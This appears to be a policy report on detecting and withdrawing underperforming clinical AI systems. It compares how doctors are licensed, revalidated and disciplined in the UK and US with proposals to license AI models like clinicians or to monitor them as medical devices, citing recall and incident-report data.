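# Detecting and withdrawing underperforming AI systems: lessons from the oversight of doctors

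## How doctors are licensed and removed, and what an AI instance is

To practise medicine, a doctor needs a licence from a public body, the licensing board, which can later restrict the licence or take it away. The United Kingdom has one national board, the General Medical Council (GMC). In the United States, licensing is done by the states, and Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* counts thirteen that have two boards each, one for each of the two American medical degrees (the MD and the DO). Boards have long tried to identify the small minority of doctors who are dangerous.

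Software built on large AI models now does some of doctors' work. It helps clinicians interpret laboratory results, dose antibiotics and respond to patients' queries, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Some of these systems will perform worse than others, and a system that did well last year may do badly this year. Somebody has to identify the bad ones and take them out of use. The oversight of doctors is the obvious place to look for lessons, but how many apply depends on how closely a hospital's AI system resembles a doctor.

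### Getting a licence

An American doctor starts with a four-year medical degree and a national examination in several parts. The doctor then does a residency, which is supervised work lasting roughly three to seven years, depending on the specialty. Every state requires at least one year of residency before it grants a full licence, according to *About Physician Licensure* from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the state boards' national association. Until then, most trainees work under a limited permit. Before issuing the full licence, the state board verifies the degree and examination results and checks FSMB's disciplinary records for the applicant.

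A medical licence covers all of medicine and names no specialty, so state licensing alone would let a psychiatrist perform heart surgery. Hospitals prevent this by granting each doctor clinical privileges, meaning permission to do specified kinds of work there. The American Medical Association's *Medical licensing requirements* warns applicants that they need a full licence before they can get privileges. Because they want privileges, most doctors also seek a certificate from a specialty board, a professional body that examines doctors in one field. *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (Young, Pei, Arnhart and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,082,187 licensed physicians at the end of 2024, of whom 84% held such a certificate.

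Hospitals must also check the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database of reports on malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Under the rules in NPDB's *Hospitals*, they must do so when a doctor applies and again every two years.

### Rechecking doctors already in practice

To renew their licences every one or two years, American doctors must show good conduct and, in nearly all states, some continuing education. The specialty boards, 24 of which belong to the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), recheck doctors more rigorously. In 2000 these boards adopted maintenance of certification, a programme of repeated testing and learning (ABMS, 2024). For years it centred on a high-stakes examination every ten years. The boards have since replaced that examination with shorter assessments spread over time, which show doctors the gaps in their knowledge and help the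 boards decide whether they stay certified (ABMS, 2025).

Under ABMS's *Standards for Continuing Certification* (2021), in force since January 2024, a doctor who does not meet the requirements gets a warning and a chance to catch up within the same cycle. A doctor who still fails can lose the certificate, though each board should offer a way to regain it. Doctors whose older certificates have no expiry date can join the programme without risking those certificates if they fail.

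A doctor who loses a certificate keeps their licence but can lose their job. NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* gives the example of a hospital whose bylaws require certification, so it automatically revokes a doctor's privileges when the certificate lapses. The hospital should not report that revocation to the NPDB, because nobody has judged the doctor's competence.

Since 2012, doctors in Britain have had to go through revalidation to keep their licence, with yearly appraisals and usually a decision every five years. The doctor brings each appraisal evidence about complaints, serious incidents, courses taken and, at least once per cycle, formal feedback from patients and colleagues. Under *The roles and responsibilities of stakeholders for revalidation*, from the General Medical Council (GMC), a senior doctor called a responsible officer then recommends revalidation,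 asks for a deferral or reports that the doctor is not taking part. The responsible officer is usually the medical director of the organisation where the doctor works, and the GMC makes the decision. Revalidation is more a review of evidence than a test, and the GMC's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* reports no statistical evidence that earlier detection has reduced referrals from employers.

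### From complaint to sanction

Rechecks follow a fixed schedule, but most disciplinary cases start with a complaint. The General Medical Council assessed 13,465 concerns about doctors in 2025, four-fifths of them from members of the public, according to its *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026). It closed 12,146 after a first review and opened 997 full investigations. In an investigation, staff collect medical records, witness statements and expert reports, and the doctor can comment. Two case examiners, one a doctor and one a lay person, then decide what to do. They ruled on 679 cases that year. They closed 309 with no action, gave advice or a warning in 126, agreed restrictions with the doctor in 60 and sent 184 to an independent tribunal.

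Tribunals concluded 160 cases in 2025. They suspended 68 doctors and struck off 48, or about one in every 8,500 on the register. These are decisions made during the year, so not all 48 cases began among that year's 13,465 concerns. More than nine in ten tribunal cases involved misconduct, a criminal conviction or both. Misconduct can include serious failures of care, so the figure does not fully separate bad behaviour from poor care. Still, it suggests that tribunals mostly strike doctors off for reasons other than having slightly worse results than their colleagues.

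American state boards follow a similar process of complaint, investigation and hearing. According to FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*, some also open an investigation once a doctor passes a set number of malpractice settlements. The sanctions are fairly similar in the two countries, and hospitals have their own versions of them.

| Effect on the doctor | UK: GMC and tribunal | US: state board | US: hospital |
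|---|---|---|---|
| Practice continues unchanged | Advice, warning | Reprimand, fine | Review of the doctor's records after the event |
| Practice continues within limits | Undertakings (agreed), conditions (imposed) | Required education, probation, restricted licence | Reduced privileges, or a supervisor who must approve procedures |
| Practice stops for a time | Suspension | Suspension | Suspension of privileges |
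| Practice ends | Erasure from the register | Revocation of the licence | Revocation of privileges |

These processes take time, so each system can also act before the allegations are proved. A British interim orders tribunal decides whether the doctor is too great a risk in the meantime, not whether the allegations are true. In 2025 such tribunals imposed conditions in 229 cases and suspended the doctor in 55. American boards can order an emergency suspension. In a hospital, a department head can suspend a doctor immediately to protect patients from imminent danger, and the doctor can contest the suspension afterwards.

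The remaining problem is tracking doctors who move to another state or hospital. About a quarter of American physicians hold licences in more than one state, and when one state disciplines a doctor, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) alerts the other boards within 24 hours. Hospitals must tell the National Practitioner Data Bank when they restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, so a 29-day suspension is not recorded there. They must also report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation.

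### Why most alarms are false

Any check on doctors, whether an examination or a statistical screen, can miss a dangerous doctor or flag a safe one, which is called a false alarm. A check's sensitivity is the share of dangerous doctors it catches. The probability that a flagged doctor is dangerous depends on the check's sensitivity, how often it raises false alarms, and the base rate, which is the share of all doctors who are dangerous.

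Suppose that 1% of doctors are dangerous, and that a check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Among 10,000 doctors, 100 are dangerous and the check catches 90. But 9,900 are safe, and 5% of 9,900 is 495. The check has flagged 585 people, and between five and six of them are safe for each one who is dangerous. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *p*, the share of flags that are correct is

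*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

which here comes to about 15%.

The check's flags are often wrong mainly because dangerous doctors are rare. If one doctor in ten were dangerous, two in three of the doctors it flagged would be dangerous. If one in a thousand were, it would flag about 55 safe doctors for each dangerous one.

This is a good reason to investigate in stages. If the 585 flagged doctors go through a second check that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated errors, about 81 dangerous doctors and 25 safe ones remain flagged, so three flags in four are correct. However, the two checks together miss 19 dangerous doctors, while the first check alone missed 10. The gain also disappears if the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the first, because it then mostly flags the same safe doctors again.

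### From base model to instance

A doctor is one person throughout all this. An AI system in a hospital is usually the work of several companies.

A developer first trains a base model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful answers. The trained model is stored as a file, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. A second company may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller body of material, such as clinic letters. This changes the weights and creates the first variant.

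Next, a hosting provider runs the model on its own machines and sends the answers over a network. To save memory, it may compress the model by storing the weights less precisely, which creates another variant even if the product name stays the same. Finally, the hospital writes standing instructions, which the model receives with every request ("follow our antibiotic guideline"), and connects tools such as a drug database or a search of patient records. These additions change the answers but not the weights, and the result is also a new variant. When the hospital switches it on, that one running deployment is an instance, which may handle thousands of conversations at once.

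One base model can quickly lead to many variants and instances. Suppose two hosts offer the same fine-tuned model, one of them in compressed form. Three hospitals use each host, and all six write their own instructions. One hospital on the compressed version then opens a second site with an identical set-up. The one base model now has eight variants (the fine-tuned model, its compressed form and six hospital versions) and seven instances in clinical use. A fault from the fine-tuning reaches all seven instances, a fault from the compression reaches four, and a badly worded instruction may reach only one.

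The US Food and Drug Administration currently regulates health AI through its process for software as a medical device. According to Penn LDI, this process works best when a single manufacturer makes a tool for one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. When one company builds the model, another fine-tunes it and third parties add plug-ins, no one is clearly accountable to the regulator.

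### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

An AI instance at a particular hospital is a little like a doctor with privileges there, but the two differ in several ways, not all of which put the AI system at a disadvantage.

- Copies share weights, and therefore faults. Two doctors from the same medical school still make largely different mistakes. A flaw in a base model can appear in every hospital at the same moment, and comparing instances with one another will not reveal it, since all of them look equally normal.
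- Testers can examine a copy whenever they like. They can put a thousand test cases to it tonight and the same thousand tomorrow, with no patient involved. No doctor would sit still for that.
- A supplier can alter a system overnight. A licence assumes that the doctor who passed the examination is more or less the doctor who turns up for work. A host that changes its compression, or a hospital that edits its instructions, may leave last month's test results describing something that no longer runs anywhere.
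- Replacement can be immediate. A suspended surgeon leaves a gap in the rota, while a hospital that has kept the previous version of its software can go back to it the same day. This helps only if the older version lacks the fault.

Doctors also have a legal protection that software lacks. A doctor under investigation could lose their livelihood, and American boards must presume the doctor innocent. The company that sells an AI system may, however, have a contract and lawyers to enforce it.

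### Three views on what to do

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 that AI systems be licensed much as clinicians are, with examinations, a supervised trial period, a defined scope of work and a board that can suspend them. Another approach is to treat the systems as products, so that the manufacturer is responsible for them, collects safety data after release (post-market surveillance) and recalls the ones that fail. A third view is that effort is better spent improving the base model and everything built on it than finding the worst systems.

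The choice between licensing and product monitoring is largely an empirical question. Removing bad performers works well if a few of them cause most of the harm, but if the harm is spread thinly across everyone, general improvement prevents more of it. Licensing relies on retesting, so it needs tests that actually find dangerous performers. Product monitoring relies on outcome statistics, which are of little use if it takes years of cases to tell a poor performer from an unlucky one. It also matters how much copies of the same model differ once hosts and hospitals have changed them. Inspecting each instance is mostly wasted work if the copies hardly differ, but if they differ a lot, a licence for the base model is little evidence that the version a patient meets is safe.

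A reliable signal of underperformance leads to withdrawal only if someone has decided in advance what level of failure should trigger it, and someone with the power to withdraw the system is willing to do so. The evidence from medicine on willingness is not obviously encouraging. Employers see their doctors at work every day, but they sent the GMC 190 of the 13,465 concerns it received in 2025.

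## The case for licensing AI systems like clinicians

Of the three approaches, licensing borrows most directly from the oversight of doctors. Boards license new doctors even though no examiner tests them on every disease and nobody can list the cases they will see. Supporters think a general-purpose AI system poses much the same problem.

According to Penn LDI, Bressman and his co-authors also compare today's worries about drift and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) with late-nineteenth-century worries about quack remedies and badly trained doctors.

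### Why device approval suits open-ended systems badly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, as Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. The maker of a program that classifies lung lesions can run it on scans with known diagnoses, count its errors and send the FDA the results. A general-purpose model might interpret a scan, choose a dose and counsel the patient. Nobody can list every such use in advance, so they can't all be tested. Device review is also designed for a fixed algorithm that the regulator examines once, but developers keep updating generative models, as Dattani (2025) explains in *From Software to Practitioner*, a summary of the licensing proposal.

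Many AI systems never go through FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports a doctor's decision without making the diagnosis. Developers put nearly all AI platforms in this category, according to *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), a Medscape article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital. Without licensing, these products often get no review.

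Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that treating clinical AI as a device is a category error, and compares it to judging a drug by the safety of its capsule. Congress wrote the device law in 1976 with physical objects in mind. In the late 1980s the FDA decided that medical software counted as a device, and it later decided that AI counted as software. Engineers design ordinary software function by function, so a reviewer can read the code and work out what each part does. But an AI model's behaviour comes from weights set during training, and two models with the same design can behave quite differently.

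The error matters because a route to market called 510(k) lets a manufacturer skip clinical trials by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. Of the 1,247 AI devices in Kim's count, 1,195 took this route. Often the older product contains no AI. Kim traces one breast-density program, approved in 2020, through a chain of predecessors back to 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain end. The agency also puts software that analyses snoring in the same risk class as software that assesses strokes.

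These are good reasons to test how a system behaves instead of comparing its design with an older product's, but weaker reasons to license it. Drugs are also products, and regulators judge them by their effects on patients. Kim favours a new FDA centre for medical AI, with drug-style regulation as another option, and mentions licensed AI practitioners only as a future possibility.

### From examination to discipline

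Under the Bressman proposal, a developer applies for a licence for its base model. Testers first put the model through "AI national board examinations" in defined competencies. In the next stage, equivalent to a doctor's residency, clinicians supervise its use in an accredited "implementation center", a health system with expertise in AI. If the results are good enough, the licensing authority decides which tasks the model may do, for which patients, and with how much autonomy.

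Each hospital then decides which tasks the system may perform on its own wards, much as it grants privileges to doctors. Its AI governance committee can permit fewer tasks than the licence does and can switch the system off if local results fall below a set threshold.

Under the proposal, the model would take updated tests every year, and the board would also review its clinical results. A digital licensing board would handle complaints and could put a system on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its licence. The proposal also includes a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. The equivalent database for doctors, the National Practitioner Data Bank, is closed to the public.

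Liability for a mistake would depend on how independently the system was working. For high-risk tasks, or under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable. When a system did lower-risk tasks with more autonomy, liability would shift to the developer. Dattani adds that clear liability rules would help a market for AI insurance develop.

Oddly, this leaves the developer with the least legal exposure on the most dangerous tasks. The arrangement makes sense if the supervising clinician can catch the errors. Chevon Rariy, who sits on the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, says in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) that clinicians are too stretched for that and that asking them to audit every output is unrealistic. If she is right, the clinician mostly serves to bear the legal liability.

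### A rural clinic with few doctors left

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, apply the idea of licensing to systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Their argument starts from the shortage of doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman says that AI can help existing doctors see more patients, but only up to a point, and that seeing more patients can worsen burnout. He thinks only systems that handle some care by themselves would add real capacity.

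His example is a publicly funded rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. To work there, an AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty examination. This is a higher bar than doctors face, since a human candidate can pass with a below-median score. The system would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases.

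If the system did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For instance, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout. A patient who now waits weeks for an appointment could have an online visit with the system, which would resolve some routine cases during the visit and pass serious or unfamiliar ones to a human.

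The weak point is the supervised period, because a clinic that has lost its doctors has few people to review the cases. Reviewers would probably have to work remotely or come from elsewhere. Bressman and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing to supervise the system in specialised centres, but the evidence would then come from a well-staffed health system whose patients may be quite different from the rural clinic's.

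### A professional certificate instead of a state licence

Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard made a similar proposal in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. Craven reports that they would hold generative AI to the same standards as human clinicians, through certification examinations, supervised practice and periodic recertification. They agree with Bressman that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction before release, and add that testing at that stage would miss some of what the system does later.

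Patel and Blumenthal describe their plan as an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme. The FDA could run it, or a new public-private national review board could certify systems and withdraw certificates. The Bressman plan is more explicit about enforcement, with roles for state boards and rules on liability. Patel and Blumenthal acknowledge that organisations able to train and assess AI systems in this way would first have to be developed and funded. Patel's employer develops medical AI models, so it has a direct interest in how such a board would work.

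### What exactly would hold the licence

A doctor's licence covers one person, but an AI licence could cover a base model, a variant or a single instance, and supporters of licensing disagree about which. Bressman and colleagues would license the base model (Trang, 2025, *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*). Bergman's rural licence covers one system in one setting, which is close to licensing the instance. He told Penn LDI that reviewing models before release regulates autonomous clinical AI at the wrong level, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

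The choice determines what happens after an update. In the earlier example of one fine-tuned model on two hosts, patients meet six variants running as seven instances. Three of those variants, running as four instances, use the compressed version. If every change to the licensed item requires a retest, the numbers are as follows.

| What holds the licence | Licences | Retests if the developer replaces the base model | Retests if the host changes its compression | Retests if a hospital with one site edits its instructions |
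|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each variant that patients meet | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Each instance | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Licensing the base model is cheap, but the compression and the instructions can both change the answers patients get, and neither would trigger a retest. The second company's fine-tuning could also go untested. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained a language model called BERT, changing only the random starting values of its final layer. Accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so the spread may well be smaller for today's models. Still, testing only the base model would not have revealed which retrained versions performed badly.

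An AI system can perform differently at a new hospital even when the model stays the same. Kim also cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which did worse on data from outside their development sets. The drop was 5% or less for about half of the systems, but more than 20% for a few. To address this, the Bressman plan has each hospital's committee vet the system locally. That leaves much of the safety work to the hospital, and a small one may not have the staff for it.

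Licensing every instance solves this problem but takes more work. Most of that work is supervised practice, which takes clinicians' time, whereas a computer can rerun the examinations overnight. If each supervised period covers 500 cases and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, supervision takes about 83 hours per instance, or 583 hours for all seven. If the developer also replaces the base model every three months and each replacement requires a new supervised period, the total is over 2,300 hours a year, more than a full-time job for one clinician. A less demanding rule would require examinations after every change and supervised practice only after large ones, but somebody would have to define which changes count as large.

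Yearly retesting misses most versions of a system that is updated frequently. If a developer releases a new version every two months, an annual test covers one version in six.

Supervised practice for AI models is better understood as a long test than as training, so the word "residency" can mislead. Rariy describes generative AI as evolving the more people use it, and the Medscape article suggests that models would improve their skills during supervised practice. But Kim points out that current medical AI models are "locked", meaning that use does not change their weights. Unlike a resident, who learns from a mistake and remains the same person, a model improves only when somebody changes it, and the improved version is no longer quite the one that the supervisors watched.

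### Objections and replies

A medical board has power over doctors partly because losing a licence can end a career. But a company that loses the licence for one model can release another, perhaps with many of the same faults and no disciplinary record. Supporters reply that the developer would still be liable for harm and that its record would be visible in the public database. These safeguards seem adequate only if the board counts a model's record against its successors. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial published with the Bressman proposal, welcomes the proposal's flexibility but calls responsibility for errors a thorny question.

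They are also unsure whether anyone could build a body like a medical board with enough expertise in AI, and expect that a central regulator will still have to assess each model's potential for harm before release. Supporters largely accept this. Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal digital board. Failing that, they would have the FDA assess models before release, so that developers need not apply to 50 states, and have state medical boards handle continuing oversight and discipline. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. Medical training and specialty bodies would help set the standards, and states would keep control of scope and supervision but would not test competence. Both plans address the objection by moving most of the technical work away from state boards.

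A licence might also make people trust an AI system too much. Patients and doctors tend to read a medical licence as a sign of general competence, which is roughly right for a person but may be wrong for an AI system. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, told Medscape that models have a "fragile frontier", meaning they can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. He therefore wants tests designed for AI rather than adapted from doctors' examinations. Doctors may also use a system for more than it was approved to do. Kim gives the example of software that only flags possible strokes for urgent review. If its flags usually turn out to be right, doctors may start treating them as diagnoses.

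Supporters answer that a licence would state the permitted tasks and that hospitals could narrow them further. They can also point out that clinicians already use many of these tools with no outside review, so some trust is already unearned. The second answer is stronger, because a written scope does little unless the software blocks other uses or somebody checks how people use it.

Some critics worry that licensing boards will keep good AI systems out to protect doctors. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, the licensing scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth recalls that boards resisted telemedicine. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would therefore bar regulators from using the rules to protect the economic interests of human incumbents.

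### Medical associations and the bill in Congress

The main medical associations want AI to assist doctors, which leaves little room for an independent licence. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls the technology "augmented intelligence" and keeps physicians at the centre of care. A *JAMA* article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argued that AI alone may come to provide better care than physicians aided by AI in cognitive work such as diagnosis. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The American College of Physicians says that AI should not replace physicians' decisions. A closely supervised licence might be compatible with these positions, but Bergman's autonomous systems would not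 be.

Some legislators and policy groups are more willing to treat AI systems like clinicians. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, another model bill for the states, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of healthcare provider. Utah is already running pilots, and Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three new ones could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

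Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, H.R. 238, in January 2025. It would let AI count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill combines a form of licensing with device regulation, but it would accept clearance through 510(k), the route that Kim criticises, and it leaves the terms of state authorisation to each state. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) still lists it there. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

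## The case for monitoring AI systems as products

When a hospital finds a faulty infusion pump, it reports the fault. The manufacturer then works out which other pumps have the same fault and repairs or collects them. Product regulation would treat clinical AI in much the same way, with added controls on how the manufacturer updates it.

Product monitoring suits AI systems because copies of a system share the same faults, so one correction from the manufacturer can reach every copy, whereas retraining a doctor helps only that doctor's patients. The manufacturer is also responsible for the finished product, including any base model it bought from another company.

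Monitoring AI systems as products would also not require a new licensing board. The FDA had authorised over 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026 (Price, 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*), and their manufacturers already have reporting duties. Kim criticises the FDA for comparing AI products with older ones, but that criticism concerns how products reach the market, not whether they should be monitored afterwards.

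AI products need monitoring after release because earlier tests can be misleading. From April 2025 to March 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) ran the second phase of its AI Airlock programme, which examined how well existing device rules work for seven AI products. One was TORTUS, which turns spoken consultations into clinical notes. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), a safeguard that removes hallucinated content worked both in simulated tests and in real use. A second safeguard, against malicious instructions, kept the notes within their proper scope in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the system. Examiners using only the simulated tests to decide whether to license TORTUS could easily have overestimated the second safeguard's effect in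 real use.

### What manufacturers must track

Post-market surveillance starts with incident reports. US manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and when it malfunctions in a way that could do so if it recurred. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public.

British rules, which the government updated in 2024, put more emphasis on continuous monitoring. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, an account of an expert roundtable in February 2026, surveillance includes performance monitoring, user feedback and clinical follow-up as well as incident reports and corrective action.

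Performance data are especially useful for AI because a system can get worse while its software stays the same. Price gives the example of the coronavirus pandemic in 2020, when hospital patients were suddenly very different from those of a few months earlier and systems that predict sepsis became much less accurate.

Manufacturers also need to know how staff use the product. Price cites an analysis of FDA reports in which most problems were technical, but problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients. An alert that helps in one hospital may go off so often in another that nurses start ignoring it.

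### Changing a model within preset limits

Nearly 45% of the FDA-authorised radiology AI devices in a 2026 analysis had received new software versions, according to *From model failure to system harm*. A US manufacturer must ordinarily file again before making a significant change. It usually does so through the 510(k) route, by showing that the new version is equivalent to the current one. After several updates, the latest version may no longer be equivalent to the first.

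A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer avoid repeated filings. The manufacturer describes in its first application the changes it expects to make, how it will make them and how it will test their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make any change the plan covers. Price describes the FDA's example of software that helps clinicians assess skin lesions. The manufacturer could extend the software to more smartphone cameras that meet the plan's specifications, after testing them. It could not sell the software directly to patients, because that would change the intended use.

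In the Airlock programme, NHS England developed a plan for managing changes to Safe Summarisation, a tool that summarises patients' records for clinicians. The plan covers changes to the prompts, the reference data, the base model and the monitoring itself. Each kind of change has a defined trigger, required evidence and human sign-off. The team continuously tracks measures such as hallucination rates and completeness, and blocks a change if the new version misses a threshold on these measures.

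Experts disagree about whether a plan should cover replacing the base model. The Safe Summarisation team would treat a replacement as a major or minor change depending on how closely the new model resembles the old one. Delegates at the February roundtable thought most replacements would fall outside a plan. If they are right, plans will save little work for products whose base model changes every few months.

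Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows each update to lower sensitivity by up to one percentage point from the previous version. Five updates could then take a system from 92% to 87% without violating the plan. Comparing each version with the one the regulator originally approved would prevent this. The delegates wanted manufacturers to track the cumulative effect and specify in the plan when that effect requires a new assessment.

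These plans are still fairly new, and the FDA has not yet used one to authorise a system that learns in use. Great Britain had no legal provision for change control plans during the Airlock's second phase. Draft regulations from 2026 would introduce them, but only for products that need assessment by an Approved Body, an independent organisation that certifies higher-risk devices.

### Corrections, removals and the recall record

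A recalled AI system may still be running with a patch installed, because a recall does not always take a product out of use. The FDA distinguishes between a correction, in which the manufacturer repairs, modifies or relabels a device where it is, and a removal, in which the device is physically moved elsewhere. Sending hospitals a patch or new instructions is a correction. The definition of a removal does not fit software well, but the nearest equivalent is shutting down a version. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report this to the FDA within ten working days.

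Recalls of AI devices are uncommon, but they tend to come early. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices, counting each recall once for every device it covered. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 of the events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

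Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and delays or losses of function for 44. After adjustment for the type of company, the clearance period and the specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances should lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data, rather like a fixed-term licence.

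Two other groups studied overlapping lists of devices: Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, and Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The second paper was published later but uses slightly older data.

| | Lee and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
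|---|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 691 | 903 |
| Recall data up to | November 2024 | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 40 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Most common problem | Diagnostic or measurement errors | Software faults | Use that differed from what the manufacturer expected |

The link between missing validation and recalls looks weaker in the data from Ren and colleagues. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one, but these groups also differed in other ways. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall, with a plausible range from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Validation before release probably reduces recalls, but it is hard to tell by how much.

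Hardware was a stronger predictor of recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. An assistant built on a language model is software alone, so the overall recall rate may be a poor guide to how often such assistants would be recalled. The low rate for software doesn't prove that it is safe, because Lee and colleagues could not count faults that manufacturers fixed in updates they did not label as recalls.

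### Errors that go unnoticed, unreported and unshared

Price argues that existing surveillance misses most of what goes wrong with medical AI. Many errors go unnoticed. For example, a hospital may not realise that a system does worse on some of its patients, and the manufacturer's documents often lack the results that would show this. Fewer than a third of 903 authorised devices came with results by sex, and fewer than a quarter with results by age.

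When staff do notice a problem, they often have no duty to report it. Individual clinicians and patients have no such duty at all, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Manufacturers file almost 97% of the reports the FDA receives about devices. Nearly a third of all reports arrive late, most of them by more than six months.

Hospitals also rarely share what they learn. A hospital that discovers a fall in an AI product's accuracy has no obvious way to tell others that use it, and gains nothing by doing so. Price wants the FDA to collect good results as well as bad ones, so that hospitals where a system works unusually well can show others how to use it. The records company Epic already pools patient data from many health systems for its own AI product, Cosmos, but only customers who contribute data can use the product.

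The reports that do reach the FDA go into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Over 98% concerned fewer than five products, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor. Those products weren't necessarily the worst, because their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

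Basic facts were often missing too. None of the reports gave the location of the event, 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. The manufacturer had classified two events as deaths, but neither report attributed the death to the device. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury after a heart-scan product gave a false negative, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

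It is hard to tell from records like these whether adding AI made a product more dangerous. A Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), describes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years TruDi was sold without AI, and at least 100 after the manufacturer added AI in 2021. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and the current owner denies any link between the AI and the injuries. The increase is worrying, but it could also reflect more operations or more diligent reporting, and MAUDE records can't establish the cause.

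The FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with a system that also covers drugs and vaccines. The new system may make reports easier to search, but it won't fill in information missing from them.

### What the Airlock programme could not settle

British surveillance rules rest on a similar assumption. The MHRA concludes that they treat changes in performance as "discrete and detectable", so regulators usually act in response to an identifiable incident. But some AI systems change gradually, and manufacturers have little guidance on what to monitor, how often, or which signals matter.

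A good average can hide poor results in a small group. DeepX, whose software helps assess possible skin cancers, raised this problem because UK datasets contain few images of darker skin. If a system catches 92% of cancers in 95% of patients but only 70% in the remaining 5%, it still catches about 91% overall, so a manufacturer that tracks only the overall figure would probably miss the problem.

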